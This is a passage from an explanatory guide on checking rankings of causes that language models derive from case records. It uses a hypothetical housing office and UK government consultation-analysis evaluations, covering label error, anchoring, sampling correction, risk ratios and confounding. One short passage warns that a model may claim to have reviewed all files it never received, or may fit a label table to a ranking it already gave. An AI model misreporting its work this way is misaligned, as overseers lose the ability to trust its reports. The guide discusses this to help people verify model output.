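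These errors were large enough to reverse a comparison. The experts found the value "stimulation", meaning novelty and excitement, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. The prompted model with the extra step labeled 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences with it.

Gemma-2-9B is a small model that fits on a modest graphics card. It has about 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Yeste and Rosso ran each version once. They cite earlier work on the same texts in which models of 12 to 123 billion parameters labelled no better than a small purpose-built classifier, but that work didn't test the models' counts. The experts had recorded only the main values in each sentence, so some of the extra labels may be secondary values that a reader would accept. We therefore can't use the figures to predict how a leading model would do on housing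 files, but they are a good reason to check its counts before using them.

Offices that keep case files on their own computers may well use small models, often compressed. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) tested how well compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter model extracted themes and their frequencies from 82 interviews. The lightly compressed versions stayed closest to the human-checked results, and the most heavily compressed ones did worst.

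The count also depends on how strictly a tool applies a label. Yeste and Rosso's main classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value and marks the value as present if the probability is above a threshold. It found 39% too few mentions with the usual threshold, and 28% too many with the threshold that gave the best labelling score. In the housing office, the wording of the instruction has a similar effect. "Mark files where a document was missing at any point" will produce more yeses than "mark files where the decision had to wait for a document".

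Whether wrong labels change the order depends on how the errors differ between categories. A count consists of the correct yeses plus the false ones:

count = recall × true number + false-alarm rate × (all records − true number)

The false-alarm rate is the share of records outside a category that the model puts into it. Suppose recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10% for every category. Among 400 late files, the model would count 180 for a problem that affected 200, and 68 for one that affected 40. The order is right, but the gap between the two problems is 112 files instead of 160.

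Now suppose that handovers affected 160 applications and missing documents affected 140. Handovers leave little trace in a file, so the model finds only 70% of them and wrongly adds 5% of the other files, for a count of 124. Missing documents leave many letters, so it finds 90% and wrongly adds 10%, for a count of 152. The summary would rank missing documents first, even though it was based on a table of labels and the arithmetic was correct. An office that has labelled a sample by hand can estimate these rates and correct the counts.

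### Questions to ask about a ranking

The manager should ask for a table that gives the label for each record, and recompute the totals from it. The labels should come from a step that processed each record before the summary was written. If a model produces the table afterward, it may fit the labels to the ranking it has already given.

To check how many records the model read, the manager can compare the number of rows with the 400 late applications in the case system and look for duplicates and files that failed to open. The evidence should come from the software's log, because the model's output may include a claim that it reviewed all the files when it received only some of them.

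**Does a rerun, or a different file order, give the same list?** The order of the files makes no difference to a true tally. The manager can run the same request several times, then shuffle the files and run it again. If missing documents and handovers keep swapping places, the office has no basis for calling either one "leading". Rewording the request is a harder test, especially if the model also chooses the categories. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments, found that GPT-5.4 produced between 196 and 288 themes depending on the wording of the prompt. On average, two lists from the same model under different prompts shared only 13% of their combined labels. Part of that difference is wording, since "late payslips" and "payslips arriving late" count as different labels. However, when the researchers compared different models, grouping similar labels gave a broadly similar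 picture.

A list that changes between runs is unreliable, but getting the same list every time doesn't show that it is correct. A search tool may return the same 100 files every time, and a program that searches for the word "outstanding" will make the same mistakes on each run.

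## Checking a ranking by recounting

A ranking depends on how the records are labelled, so the direct way to test it is to have people correct the labels and count again. British civil servants have done this with tens of thousands of consultation answers. The order of the themes usually changed little, but for one question a different theme came first after the recount.

### The evaluations and their main score

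The Incubator for AI, a team in the science ministry, both built and evaluated the Consult tool. Consult drafts themes, which officials edit and approve before it labels the answers. In the evaluations, reviewers saw each answer with the model's themes already ticked and changed any ticks they disagreed with. The evaluators then compared the ticks before and after.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test on a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation drew over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Six officials divided the answers among themselves, so only one person checked each answer. They left the model's themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

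F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a late housing application had two problems, missing documents and a handover, and the model labels only the missing documents. Precision is 100%, because the one label is right, and recall is 50%, because the model found one of the two problems. F1 is 0.67, lower than the simple average of 0.75, because the formula gives more weight to the lower figure. The Consult evaluators calculate F1 for each answer and then average the scores.

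The largest test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. One reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers, and F1 was 0.816. Two reviewers separately checked each of the other 17,000, and F1 between the two people was 0.710. Excluding themes found in fewer than 5% of answers, themes moved half a rank on average between the model's order and the reviewers' order. No theme moved more than three places, and the order didn't change in five questions. The evaluation doesn't give counts for each theme, so a reader can't tell whether first place changed in any of the other 12 questions.

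Consult also sorted responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. Two groups of reviewers checked Consult's labels, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers the department's similar tool and includes a test in which people labelled answers without seeing the tool's labels.

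| Consultation or test | Did people see the tool's labels first? | F1, tool and person | F1, person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water Commission | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Transport, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Not reported |
| Transport, blind test | No | 0.75 | Not reported |

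### A question in which first place changed

Makinson and colleagues publish full counts for Question 2 of the Scottish consultation, with letters in place of the theme names.

| Theme | Consult's count | Removed by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 |
| D | 61 | 13 | 14 | 62 |
| E | 68 | 11 | 17 | 74 |
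| F | 53 | 11 | 29 | 71 |
| G | 41 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| H | 11 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| I | 16 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| J | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Consult ranked theme A first by a margin of 41 answers, but the reviewers ranked theme B first by 79. An official who relied on Consult's count would have told ministers that A was the leading theme.

Makinson and colleagues describe the two rankings across the consultation as "near-identical", and the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* makes much the same claim. Question 2 did best of the six on their main measure, with its themes moving only 0.4 places on average. They also point out that the same three themes stayed in the top three. Both statements are correct, but an average movement counts a swap between first and second place the same as a swap between fifth and sixth. That is enough for a reader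 who wants to know roughly which themes matter, but a manager who will act only on the leading cause needs to know whether first place changed.

The illustration uses Question 2 because it had the fewest themes. In four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places in the ranking.

### Correcting a count

The number of correct labels in a category equals the assigned count times precision, and also the true count times recall. Setting the two equal gives the correction:

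true count = assigned count × precision ÷ recall

For theme A, the reviewers kept 234 of Consult's 318 labels, so precision was 234 ÷ 318, or 73.6%. The reviewers' own total was 250, so recall was 234 ÷ 250, or 93.6%. The corrected count is 318 × 0.736 ÷ 0.936 = 250.

For theme B, they kept 259 of the 277 labels, so precision was 93.5%. They found 329 answers that fit the theme in all, so recall was 259 ÷ 329, or 78.7%. The corrected count is 277 × 0.935 ÷ 0.787 = 329.

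The formula only returns the reviewers' own totals here, because they had checked every answer. It becomes useful when people have checked only a sample and the office applies the sample's precision and recall to the full count. To estimate recall, the sample must include records that the model left out of the category. If the Scottish reviewers had looked only at the answers Consult assigned to A and B, they would have corrected the counts to 234 and 259. That would have put the themes in the right order, but with B ahead by 25 answers instead of 79.

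### Why a good average score can hide a wrong order

The order of themes A and B was wrong even though their separate F1 scores looked good and were almost equal, at 0.82 for A and 0.85 for B. Such scores don't guarantee the right order because F1 falls with every error, whereas wrongly assigned and missed records offset each other in a count.

Consult wrongly assigned 84 answers to theme A and missed 16, for a total of 100 errors and a count that was 68 too high. For theme B, it wrongly assigned 18 and missed 70, for a total of 88 errors and a count that was 52 too low. Together, the two miscounts changed the gap between the themes by 120 answers.

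Correcting the counts with average rates can't change a ranking, because it multiplies every count by the same number. Across all ten themes in Question 2, Consult's precision was 84.6% and its recall 79.0%. Applying those rates to every theme gives 341 for A and 297 for B, so A still comes first. An office therefore needs separate rates for at least the categories competing for first place. For the same reason, undercounting every category by the same proportion doesn't affect the ranking. In the disability benefits evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so Consult had counted too few themes overall, but the order stayed fairly stable.

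A classifier can produce very different counts with nearly the same F1. Yeste and Rosso's classifier counted 28% too many values with one set of thresholds and came within 1% of the experts' total with another, but its F1 was practically the same in both cases.

The Department for Transport compared the order of themes directly, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across the 11 questions in its blind test, the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.98, and a higher F1 didn't always come with a higher correlation. One question had an F1 of 0.66 and a correlation of 0.96, while another had an F1 of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.51, because two-thirds of its themes had very similar counts and small errors were enough to reorder them. The department also had several models vote on each label and found that this particularly improved the order of the themes.

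Errors in the Scottish test were concentrated in a few themes. Theme A accounted for more than half of all removals in Question 2, and theme B for nearly a third of the additions. If most corrections in a first batch of checked files involve one category, its definition probably needs rewriting, and a manager can save time by doing that before anyone checks the rest.

### How the list of categories decides the winner

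Even if every label is correct, the ranking covers only the categories on the list. Dividing a category can move it out of first place, as with "missing documents" in the housing office. If the Scottish officials had split Theme B into two themes with fewer than 250 answers each, both would have ranked below Theme A.

Merging categories can have the opposite effect. By the reviewers' count, A had 250 answers and C had 142. If the officials had combined them, the new theme would have contained 392 answers minus those that mentioned both. It would have ranked above B, which had 329, if fewer than 63 answers overlapped. Adding the two old totals counts records in both categories twice, so someone has to recount the records to get the right total for a merged category.

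Officials make such choices for good reasons. The Scottish team split one theme about "all protected characteristics", such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform. Reviewers of the transport tool struggled to decide whether accessible travel should be one theme or a separate theme for each type of transport. Splitting it could keep it from ranking near the top.

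In the housing office, "missing documents" is a broad category, while "handover between teams" and "handover during sick leave" would be narrow ones. The manager should set categories at a similar level of detail before seeing any totals, preferably with each one matching something the office could fix. Recounting under a second reasonable grouping also helps. If the top-ranked cause changes, the grouping should be stated next to the ranking in the summary.

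A category that is missing from the list gets a count of zero, however good the model is. Scottish reviewers could mark an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that no listed theme covered. They did so 793 times, while Consult did so 47 times. The reviewers' total averages about 132 answers per question, nearly as many as the 142 in the third-largest theme of Question 2.

Not all of these marks point to a missing theme. Some reviewers used "Other" for negative answers they couldn't place, and some had overlooked a theme that was on the list. About a third of the time that reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given". But reviewers also found new themes that they considered important, and Consult hardly ever flagged these. In hindsight, they felt that Consult's first, longer list had covered most of the "Other" answers. Consult had then condensed that list and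 the officials had edited it, and the final version no longer covered those answers.

In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, so its list left out less. In the blind test, the transport tool worked without human help and found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found.

The housing manager should therefore read the files marked "other" before accepting a ranking. If 60 of them describe a wait for an inspector, the office needs an inspection category, and the model has to label all 400 late files again.

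### Did reviewers agree because they saw the labels first?

People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who would have left a box empty may keep a plausible tick suggested by the model. The corrected labels then resemble the model's labels partly because the reviewer started from them, and F1 is too high. Scottish reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer, and reviewers in the disability benefits test spent 19.

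The transport evaluation is the best evidence on this point because it used both designs. The tool's F1 was 0.75 against labels that people had assigned blind, and 0.93 against labels that people had produced by editing the tool's own. Recall was similar in the two tests, at 0.90 and 0.93, but precision was 0.71 in the blind test and 0.96 in the editing test. The tool assigned many themes that blind labellers had not, but reviewers who saw its labels removed very few of them.

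Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would tired blind labellers who missed themes that the tool correctly found. The two tests also used different consultations, and crowdworkers did much of the blind labelling, while social researchers did the editing.

Two questions in the evaluation, with 50 answers each, allow a closer comparison. The researchers agreed with one another about equally well on both, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Kappa between the tool's labels and the human labels was 0.60 on the first question, where a researcher had labelled blind, and 0.92 on the second, where reviewers edited the tool's labels. Two questions are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the difference is large enough that offices should take anchoring seriously.

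A proper experiment would randomly assign reviewers to two groups, give both groups the same answers, and show the model's labels to only one. The Scottish, disability benefits and transport evaluations did not do this. The housing office could do it in a day or two with 50 files and a few caseworkers, and compare the two groups' totals for each category.

The evaluators also have a reasonable case. Makinson and colleagues argue that there is no objectively correct way to assign themes, so the fair standard is how well two people agree. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers chose identical themes for 62% of answers, with an F1 of 0.81. Consult's figures were slightly lower, at 60% and 0.76. Reviewers also overruled the model often, adding 1,671 labels and removing 763 across the Scottish consultation. When two people both see the model's labels, anchoring should also raise their agreement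 with each other.

The disability benefits evaluation concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers better than reviewers agreed with each other, at 0.816 against 0.710. However, those scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. Scores in the same evaluation can differ widely between phases. On answers collected through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86 on the same three questions. A fair comparison would take both scores from the same answers in the same phase.

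A similar problem affects the Water Commission figures. The UK government reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match, while each group had only one. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's page of evaluation summaries, gives the fairer figure. It reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64–69% of answers, which is still higher than 55%, but by much less.

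If 64% and 69% are the figures for the two groups, all three must have agreed on about 50% of answers. The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so they chose the same answer as each other but a different one from Consult on only about 5%. This would happen if the tool were excellent, but also if both groups started from the same ticks.

The evaluators' strongest evidence comes from the blind transport test. Three crowdworkers labelled each answer to eight of its questions without seeing the tool's labels. On all eight, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another, by 0.02 to 0.05 in kappa. Consult did less well in an earlier test, for which DSIT had a senior policy adviser set the correct themes for a sample of past answers. Consult matched the adviser on 62% of them, while two other advisers matched on 70–73%. At the time, Consult used GPT-4o, a 2024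 model, and a newer one would probably do better.

A model can agree with a person as closely as two people agree with each other and still produce a worse ranking. Six reviewers have different habits, so some of their mistakes cancel out in the totals. A single model that misapplies theme A may make the same mistake in every answer, which would skew that theme's total.

In Question 2, anchoring would have pulled the reviewers towards Consult's order, which put A first. They reversed it anyway, so B's true lead may be larger than 79. But each answer had only one reviewer, so we don't know how a second person would have counted.

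### How certain is first place?

Most offices can't check every file, and checking only a sample adds uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model counted missing documents in 152 of the 400 late housing files and handovers in 124. To check that ranking, caseworkers could label 100 of the files, chosen at random, without seeing the model's labels.

| | Model, all 400 files | Model, 100 checked files | Caseworkers, same 100 files | Wrongly assigned | Missed |
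|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | 152 | 38 | 35 | 7 | 4 |
| Handovers | 124 | 31 | 40 | 3 | 12 |

The office can correct each count by adding the average error found in the sample, scaled up to all the files:

corrected count = model's count + all files × (caseworkers' share − model's share)

Both shares come from the checked files. This gives 152 + 400 × (0.35 − 0.38) = 140 for missing documents and 124 + 400 × (0.40 − 0.31) = 160 for handovers, so handovers move into first place.

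Statisticians call this a design-based correction because it relies on the random choice of files, not on assumptions about the model's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. Yeste and Rosso tested it on differences between texts from nine languages, with about 58 expert-labelled documents per language. Its best version detected 86% of the clear differences, compared with 74% for the expert-labelled documents alone and 49% for the classifier's counts alone. With only about six expert-labelled documents per language, it did worse than the classifier's counts alone.

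The error rates used to correct a count should come from the same kind of files as the count. Yeste and Rosso also tried correcting counts from manifestos and news articles with the same error rates. This exaggerated the differences between the two by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, because the classifier made mistakes at different rates in each. A housing office takes a similar risk if it corrects this year's counts with last year's error rates.

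To find out how secure the new first place is, the manager can resample the checked files.

1. Draw 100 files at random from the 100 checked ones, putting each back before drawing the next. Some files will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Recalculate both corrected counts from this new set.
3. Note which problem comes first.
4. Repeat 2,000 times.

If no file in the sample contains more than one error, handovers come first in about 82% of the draws, missing documents come first in about 13%, and the two are level in the rest. An office might decide in advance to name a leading cause only if it comes first in at least 95% of draws. Handovers fall short of that, so the office would treat the two causes as tied. The summary could read "handovers and missing documents are the two most common problems, and our check can't show which is more common".

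The resampling has to include the corrections people made to the labels. The transport tool resamples the answers with its own labels, which shows how much the results depend on who responded but leaves out labelling errors. The same resampling with Consult's labels for Question 2 would put theme A first in about 95% of draws or more, although the reviewers put theme B first.

The model's own confidence is no substitute for checking either. The Department for Transport found that its models gave each label a probability close to certain, even when reviewers judged the label wrong.

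Published rankings often don't show ties. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult to help identify themes, lists the "top five themes" in 361 answers about what people most want from the water system. The third, fourth and fifth are climate resilience at 11%, holistic water management at 10% and regulation and accountability at 9%. Each is one percentage point, or about four answers, behind the one before it. In the Scottish Question 2, reviewers changed the counts of most mid-sized themes by more than that, and changed theme C's count by 33. The Commission could have listed the three themes as joint third.

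## When the most frequent factor is not the main cause

Suppose caseworkers have corrected every label in the housing office's records, so the counts are exact. Of the 400 late applications, 240 had missing documents and 100 had a handover. The summary ranks the two factors correctly, but it also calls missing documents the "leading cause". The manager still doesn't know whether fewer decisions would run late if every application arrived complete.

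### Three meanings of "cause"

In case data, a "cause" can be a code someone entered, a factor someone mentioned, or something whose removal would have changed the outcome.

A caseworker closing a late file chooses a code such as "missing documents" from a menu. British police officers similarly record codes for contributory factors after a road collision. The Department for Transport's *Guide to contributory factors for reported road casualties Great Britain* describes the police codes as largely subjective. They reflect the officer's opinion at the time of reporting, which may not follow an extensive investigation.

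Models that label case files mostly count passages that mention a factor, such as a note that the office chased an applicant for a payslip. These mentions depend on what the writer noticed. For *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two safety experts marked the causes described in 530 US construction accident reports. Workers' behaviour appeared in 41.5% of the reports and managerial failings, such as poor training, in 6.4%. The reports alone can't show whether management rarely contributes to accidents or investigators mostly write down what they can see on the site.

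An official code and a written narrative can differ even for the same event. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six models the police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models coded details such as the light, the road surface and how the vehicles collided. The best model, GPT-5.5 High, matched the official database less often than always choosing the most common official code would have. The models may have misread the narratives, the official codes may be wrong, or the narratives may not have mentioned the details.

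The manager needs the third meaning, removal, because the office plans to remove something. Epidemiologists use it when they estimate the share of disease a risk factor accounts for. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* defines that share as the proportion of disease or death that a change in exposure could prevent if other conditions stayed the same. No housing file contains this information directly, because it concerns what would have happened if the exposure had been different.

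### Late applications compared with on-time ones

To estimate the effect of removing a factor, the manager needs a comparison group of cases without the bad outcome, which here are the 1,600 applications that the office decided on time. Suppose 928 of them had missing documents and 80 had a handover.

| Applications | Late | On time | Total | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With missing documents | 240 | 928 | 1,168 | 20.5% |
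| Without missing documents | 160 | 672 | 832 | 19.2% |
| With a handover | 100 | 80 | 180 | 55.6% |
| Without a handover | 300 | 1,520 | 1,820 | 16.5% |

Missing documents are common in late applications mainly because they are common in all applications. They appear in 60% of late applications and 58% of on-time ones. Handovers appear in 25% of late applications but only 5% of on-time ones.

Two calculations turn the table into a ranking:

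risk ratio = share late with the factor ÷ share late without it

excess late cases = late cases with the factor − (all cases with the factor × share late without it)

For missing documents, the risk ratio is 20.5 ÷ 19.2, or about 1.07. If the 1,168 applications with missing documents had run late as often as the others, about 225 would have been late instead of 240, so the excess is about 15. For handovers, the risk ratio is about 3.4. If the 180 applications with handovers had run late as often as the others, about 30 would have been late instead of 100, so the excess is about 70, and handovers rank well above missing documents on both measures.

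The manager should rank by excess cases, because a very rare problem can have a high risk ratio. If a burst pipe had destroyed ten files and all ten decisions had been late, the risk ratio would have been about 5.1, higher than for handovers, but there would have been only 8 excess cases.

Psychologists use the term "null contingency" when an outcome is equally likely with and without a possible cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) explains that such data give insufficient evidence of a causal link. Missing documents are close to a null contingency. If the 2,000 applications are a fair sample of how the office works, the 95% range for their risk ratio is about 0.9 to 1.3, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The range for handovers is about 2.9 to 4.0.

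Together, the two excesses come to only about 86 of the 400 late decisions. Most of the delay probably has other causes, such as the wait for an inspector, and one of those could account for more late decisions than handovers do.

### Why late files alone are not enough

If the manager had given the model only the 400 late files, it could have counted 240 and 100 correctly but could not have calculated a risk ratio. The same 240 late files could support very different conclusions, depending on what the files that were not late showed.

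| On-time applications with missing documents | Risk ratio | Excess late cases |
|---|---|---|
| 320 of 1,600 | 3.9 | 178 |
| 928 of 1,600 | 1.07 | 15 |
| 1,200 of 1,600 | 0.6 | None |

In the last row, applications with missing documents ran late less often than the others. This could happen if the office gave them extra attention.

Collections of incident reports usually don't show how often a factor is present when nothing goes wrong, because staff write a report only when something does. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* covers 81 reports of serious surgical incidents at a Scottish teaching hospital. The most frequent entry, in 24 of them, was a staff shortage that seriously compromised care. To judge how many of those incidents full staffing would have prevented, a reader would also need to know how often the wards were short of staff on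 days without a serious incident.

The housing office doesn't have to read all 1,600 on-time files. It could read a random 200 and multiply the counts by eight. It should find about 116 with missing documents and about 10 with a handover. The handover count could easily fall anywhere between about 5 and 18 by chance, but the risk ratio would still be above 2. This is a case-control study, which compares cases that had a bad outcome with a selection of cases that did not. *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data* applied this method to routine hospital records, partly because so many incidents go unreported.

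Detailed dates in the late files can also help. In application 1173, for example, they showed that the missing proof of income did not make the decision late. Caseworkers could ask whether each late decision would have been on time without the problem, and count those that would. That count would be much better evidence than a count of mentions, but it requires complete dates and a judgement about what the office would otherwise have done in each case.

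### What else could explain the difference

The excess of 70 late applications estimates the effect of removing handovers only if nothing else explains why they ran late. Complexity might explain it, because complex applications take longer and caseworkers may hand them over more often. The following breakdown adds up to the same handover counts as before.

| Type of application | Handover | Number | Late | Share late |
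|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Yes | 160 | 98 | 61% |
| Complex | No | 240 | 147 | 61% |
| Simple | Yes | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Simple | No | 1,580 | 153 | 10% |

In this version, handovers make no difference to applications of the same type, and ending them might not prevent any late decisions. The manager can check for this by making the comparison separately for complex and simple applications, if the files show which is which.

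A third factor could fully explain a ratio of 3.4 only if it were at least 3.4 times as common among applications with a handover as among the rest, and multiplied the risk of lateness by at least 3.4. Complexity meets both conditions in the table. A much weaker factor could produce a ratio of 1.07, or hide a real effect of missing documents.

Some handovers may also be a result of delay, because an application that is running late stays open longer and has more time to change hands. Counting only handovers in the first two weeks, when nearly all applications are still open, would remove most of this problem.

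The comparison also depends on staff having recorded problems equally well in late and on-time files. A caseworker who has to explain a late decision may note a handover that they would leave out of a file that went smoothly. If staff recorded only half of the handovers in on-time files, the true number in those files is 160, the risk ratio falls to about 2.2 and the excess to about 55. An automatic log of each file's assigned caseworker would avoid this problem, because the software makes the same entry whether or not the decision is late. Errors in the model's labels can distort the comparison in the same way, so the recount has to include on-time files.

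### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Many cases have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the outcome. Suppose an application has ten days to spare but loses seven to a missing payslip and another seven to a handover, so the decision is four days late. Preventing either delay would have kept the decision on time. If a cause's share is the percentage of late decisions that would have been on time without it, then across many such files each problem has a share of 100%, and the two shares total 200%.

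The opposite can happen as well. In application 1173, the inspection took place two weeks after the decision was due. If the proof of income had also arrived after the due date, removing either problem alone would still have left the decision late. Each problem would get a share of zero, even though removing both could have prevented the delay.

The overlap can be large in medical statistics. According to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, a global study attributed deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking (39.1%), alcohol (31.8%), a diet low in fruit (19.0%), high body mass (18.6%) and chewing tobacco (7.3%), which add up to 115.8%. In *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the total for ischaemic heart disease is almost 270%. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that some factors also act through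 others, as when inactivity leads to obesity. The resulting illness then counts towards both.

Epidemiologists often combine the shares by multiplication:

combined share = 1 − (1 − share of factor 1) × (1 − share of factor 2) × …

For the five cancer risks, the formula gives 74.6%. It assumes that the factors act independently, which may not be true in an office where long waits for documents lead to handovers.

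There may therefore be no single ranking of causes. Fixing handovers might prevent 70 late decisions if the office does it first, but fewer if it has already hired more inspectors. The manager could ask how many late decisions the office might prevent by fixing each problem alone, and by fixing the combinations it could realistically fix together. A pie chart of causes would be misleading because its slices have to add up to 100%.

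### What incident reports can show

Hospitals and airlines have collected incident reports for decades, and the organisations that publish them are careful not to overstate what the counts show. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) covers 804,069 incidents that staff and others recorded between January and March 2026. It warns that the data show how many incidents people recorded, not how many occurred. Recording rates at general hospital trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. A low rate may mean that staff recorded few of the incidents that occurred, and a high rate may reflect a more open culture. Government regulators nevertheless used reports from an earlier national system to assess hospital safety, as Howell, Burns and colleagues note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015).

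Recording habits also affect how problems rank. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of earlier research, found that health workers were more likely to report severe incidents than mild ones, and rare incidents than frequent ones. A ranking by number of reports may therefore place an everyday problem too low. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* compared incident reports with patient complaints and reviews of deaths, and found that the reports rarely covered diagnostic errors or delays in treatment. In *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*, a systematic review of patients' records found far more harmful events than voluntary reporting did, and the types of event also differed.

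The housing office has the advantage of a file for every application, whether or not anything went wrong. But notes in a file are often voluntary, like incident reports, so a count may still be too low for problems that leave little trace, such as those with handovers.

### How well language models assign causes

Models are good at labelling what kind of event a report describes. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether a medication error was involved in each of 200 Swedish incident reports, and it agreed with pharmacists on 192. Agreement on the subcategory was 76.5%. The best model tested by Nguyen and colleagues almost always identified the type of construction accident, such as a fall. Models also recovered the general meaning of many causes, but often failed to select the exact passages the experts had marked.

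Language models do worse when they have to name a full set of causes. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025) compared models' output with reference codes for human factors, such as poor judgement or lack of training, in about 100 US aviation accidents. GPT-5-mini named at least one correct code in 88% of cases but the exact set in only 7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 12%. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task got the exact set in 18%. GPT-5-mini's precision was 36%, and its published scores imply that it assigned more than twice as many codes as the reference contained. Ranking causes from those codes would be risky, even though most accidents had at least one correct code.

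Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four models for the root causes of 19 radiotherapy incidents and compared the answers with published expert reports. On average, 61–70% of each model's causes matched the experts' causes, and the models found 69–80% of the causes the experts listed. Medical physicists who reviewed the answers accepted more of them, 77–92%, because the published reports didn't list every valid cause. The reviewers also found invented or unsupported content in 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 61% of o3's, though most of it was minor. One of the 19 reports described a routine alert in which nothing had failed, but three models still gave root causes. The fourth gave none, which the physicists considered correct, but that answer failed every measure in the study.

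The instructions can change the result as much as the choice of model. *G-SHARE* (2026) used a model to assign one of seven causes to each of 266 short reports from Chinese nuclear power plants. With basic step-by-step questions, the model attributed 144 reports to rule violations and 64 to insufficient knowledge. With more precise instructions, the same model attributed 262 to violations and 2 to insufficient knowledge. A manager planning staff training would draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of results.

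The more precise version matched an expert on 25 of 30 reports, compared with 17 when the model chose a cause in one step. But answering "violation" every time would have matched 23, and the more precise version missed all three cases that the expert attributed to management.

Most of these tests use an expert's opinion as the correct answer, so a high score means that the model reads reports as the expert does. *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) found that models can agree with experts while departing from the official codes. On 50 crash narratives, four general models agreed with human experts more closely than specialised classifiers did, although the classifiers were slightly better at reproducing the official codes. The four models also agreed with one another 94.3% of the time.

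Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tested small language models on 260 incidents in instrument readings, each with a known cause. The best model was right in 59.2% of incidents when it received the evidence from conventional detection software without the software's verdict, which was right in 90.0%. When the models had only the raw readings, one blamed a faulty instrument in 258 of the 260 incidents and another did so in 259. Ranking causes by how often these two models named them would have put faulty instruments far ahead, regardless of the actual causes.

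Many of these models are small or more than a year old, and newer ones will probably match experts more closely. But a newer model still won't have the on-time files that the manager left out. If the manager provides labels for all 2,000 applications, a model that can run code can calculate the risk ratios in seconds.

### What a frequency list is good for

A frequency list takes little work to produce and gives an office a place to start. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises against using its confidential incident reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards that need further analysis. *Critical illness in prisons*, a study of healthcare incidents in English prisons, acknowledges selection, reporting and hindsight biases in its data, but finds the reports useful for generating hypotheses. NHS England, in its *Learn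 from patient safety events service data principles* (2021), also accepts lists of the most frequent types of event, and asks users to describe the events as "recorded" in every table and figure.

A frequent problem can also matter for reasons other than delay. The housing office had to deal with missing documents in 1,168 applications, and sending fewer reminder letters would save staff time even if decisions came no sooner. The manager can therefore use the original ranking as a list of what to investigate, under a title such as "problems recorded most often in late files".

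## What a recommendation needs beyond the records

The housing summary advises the manager that "the office should require complete documents at intake." The only reason it gives is that missing documents are the leading cause of late decisions. But the advice also depends on assumptions about applicants, the law and the future, which closed files describe poorly or not at all.

| Premise | Can case records support it? | What the housing files show |
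|---|---|---|
| Late decisions are a real problem | Yes, if the dates are right | 400 of 2,000 decisions came late |
| Missing documents cause late decisions | Partly, with on-time files for comparison | About 15 excess late cases |
| The rule would make documents arrive sooner | Barely | Some files explain why a document was missing |
| The benefit would exceed the cost and harm | Partly | The rule would affect 1,168 applications |
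| No better option is missing | Partly | Handovers have about 70 excess late cases |
| The office has the authority to make the rule | No | Nothing |

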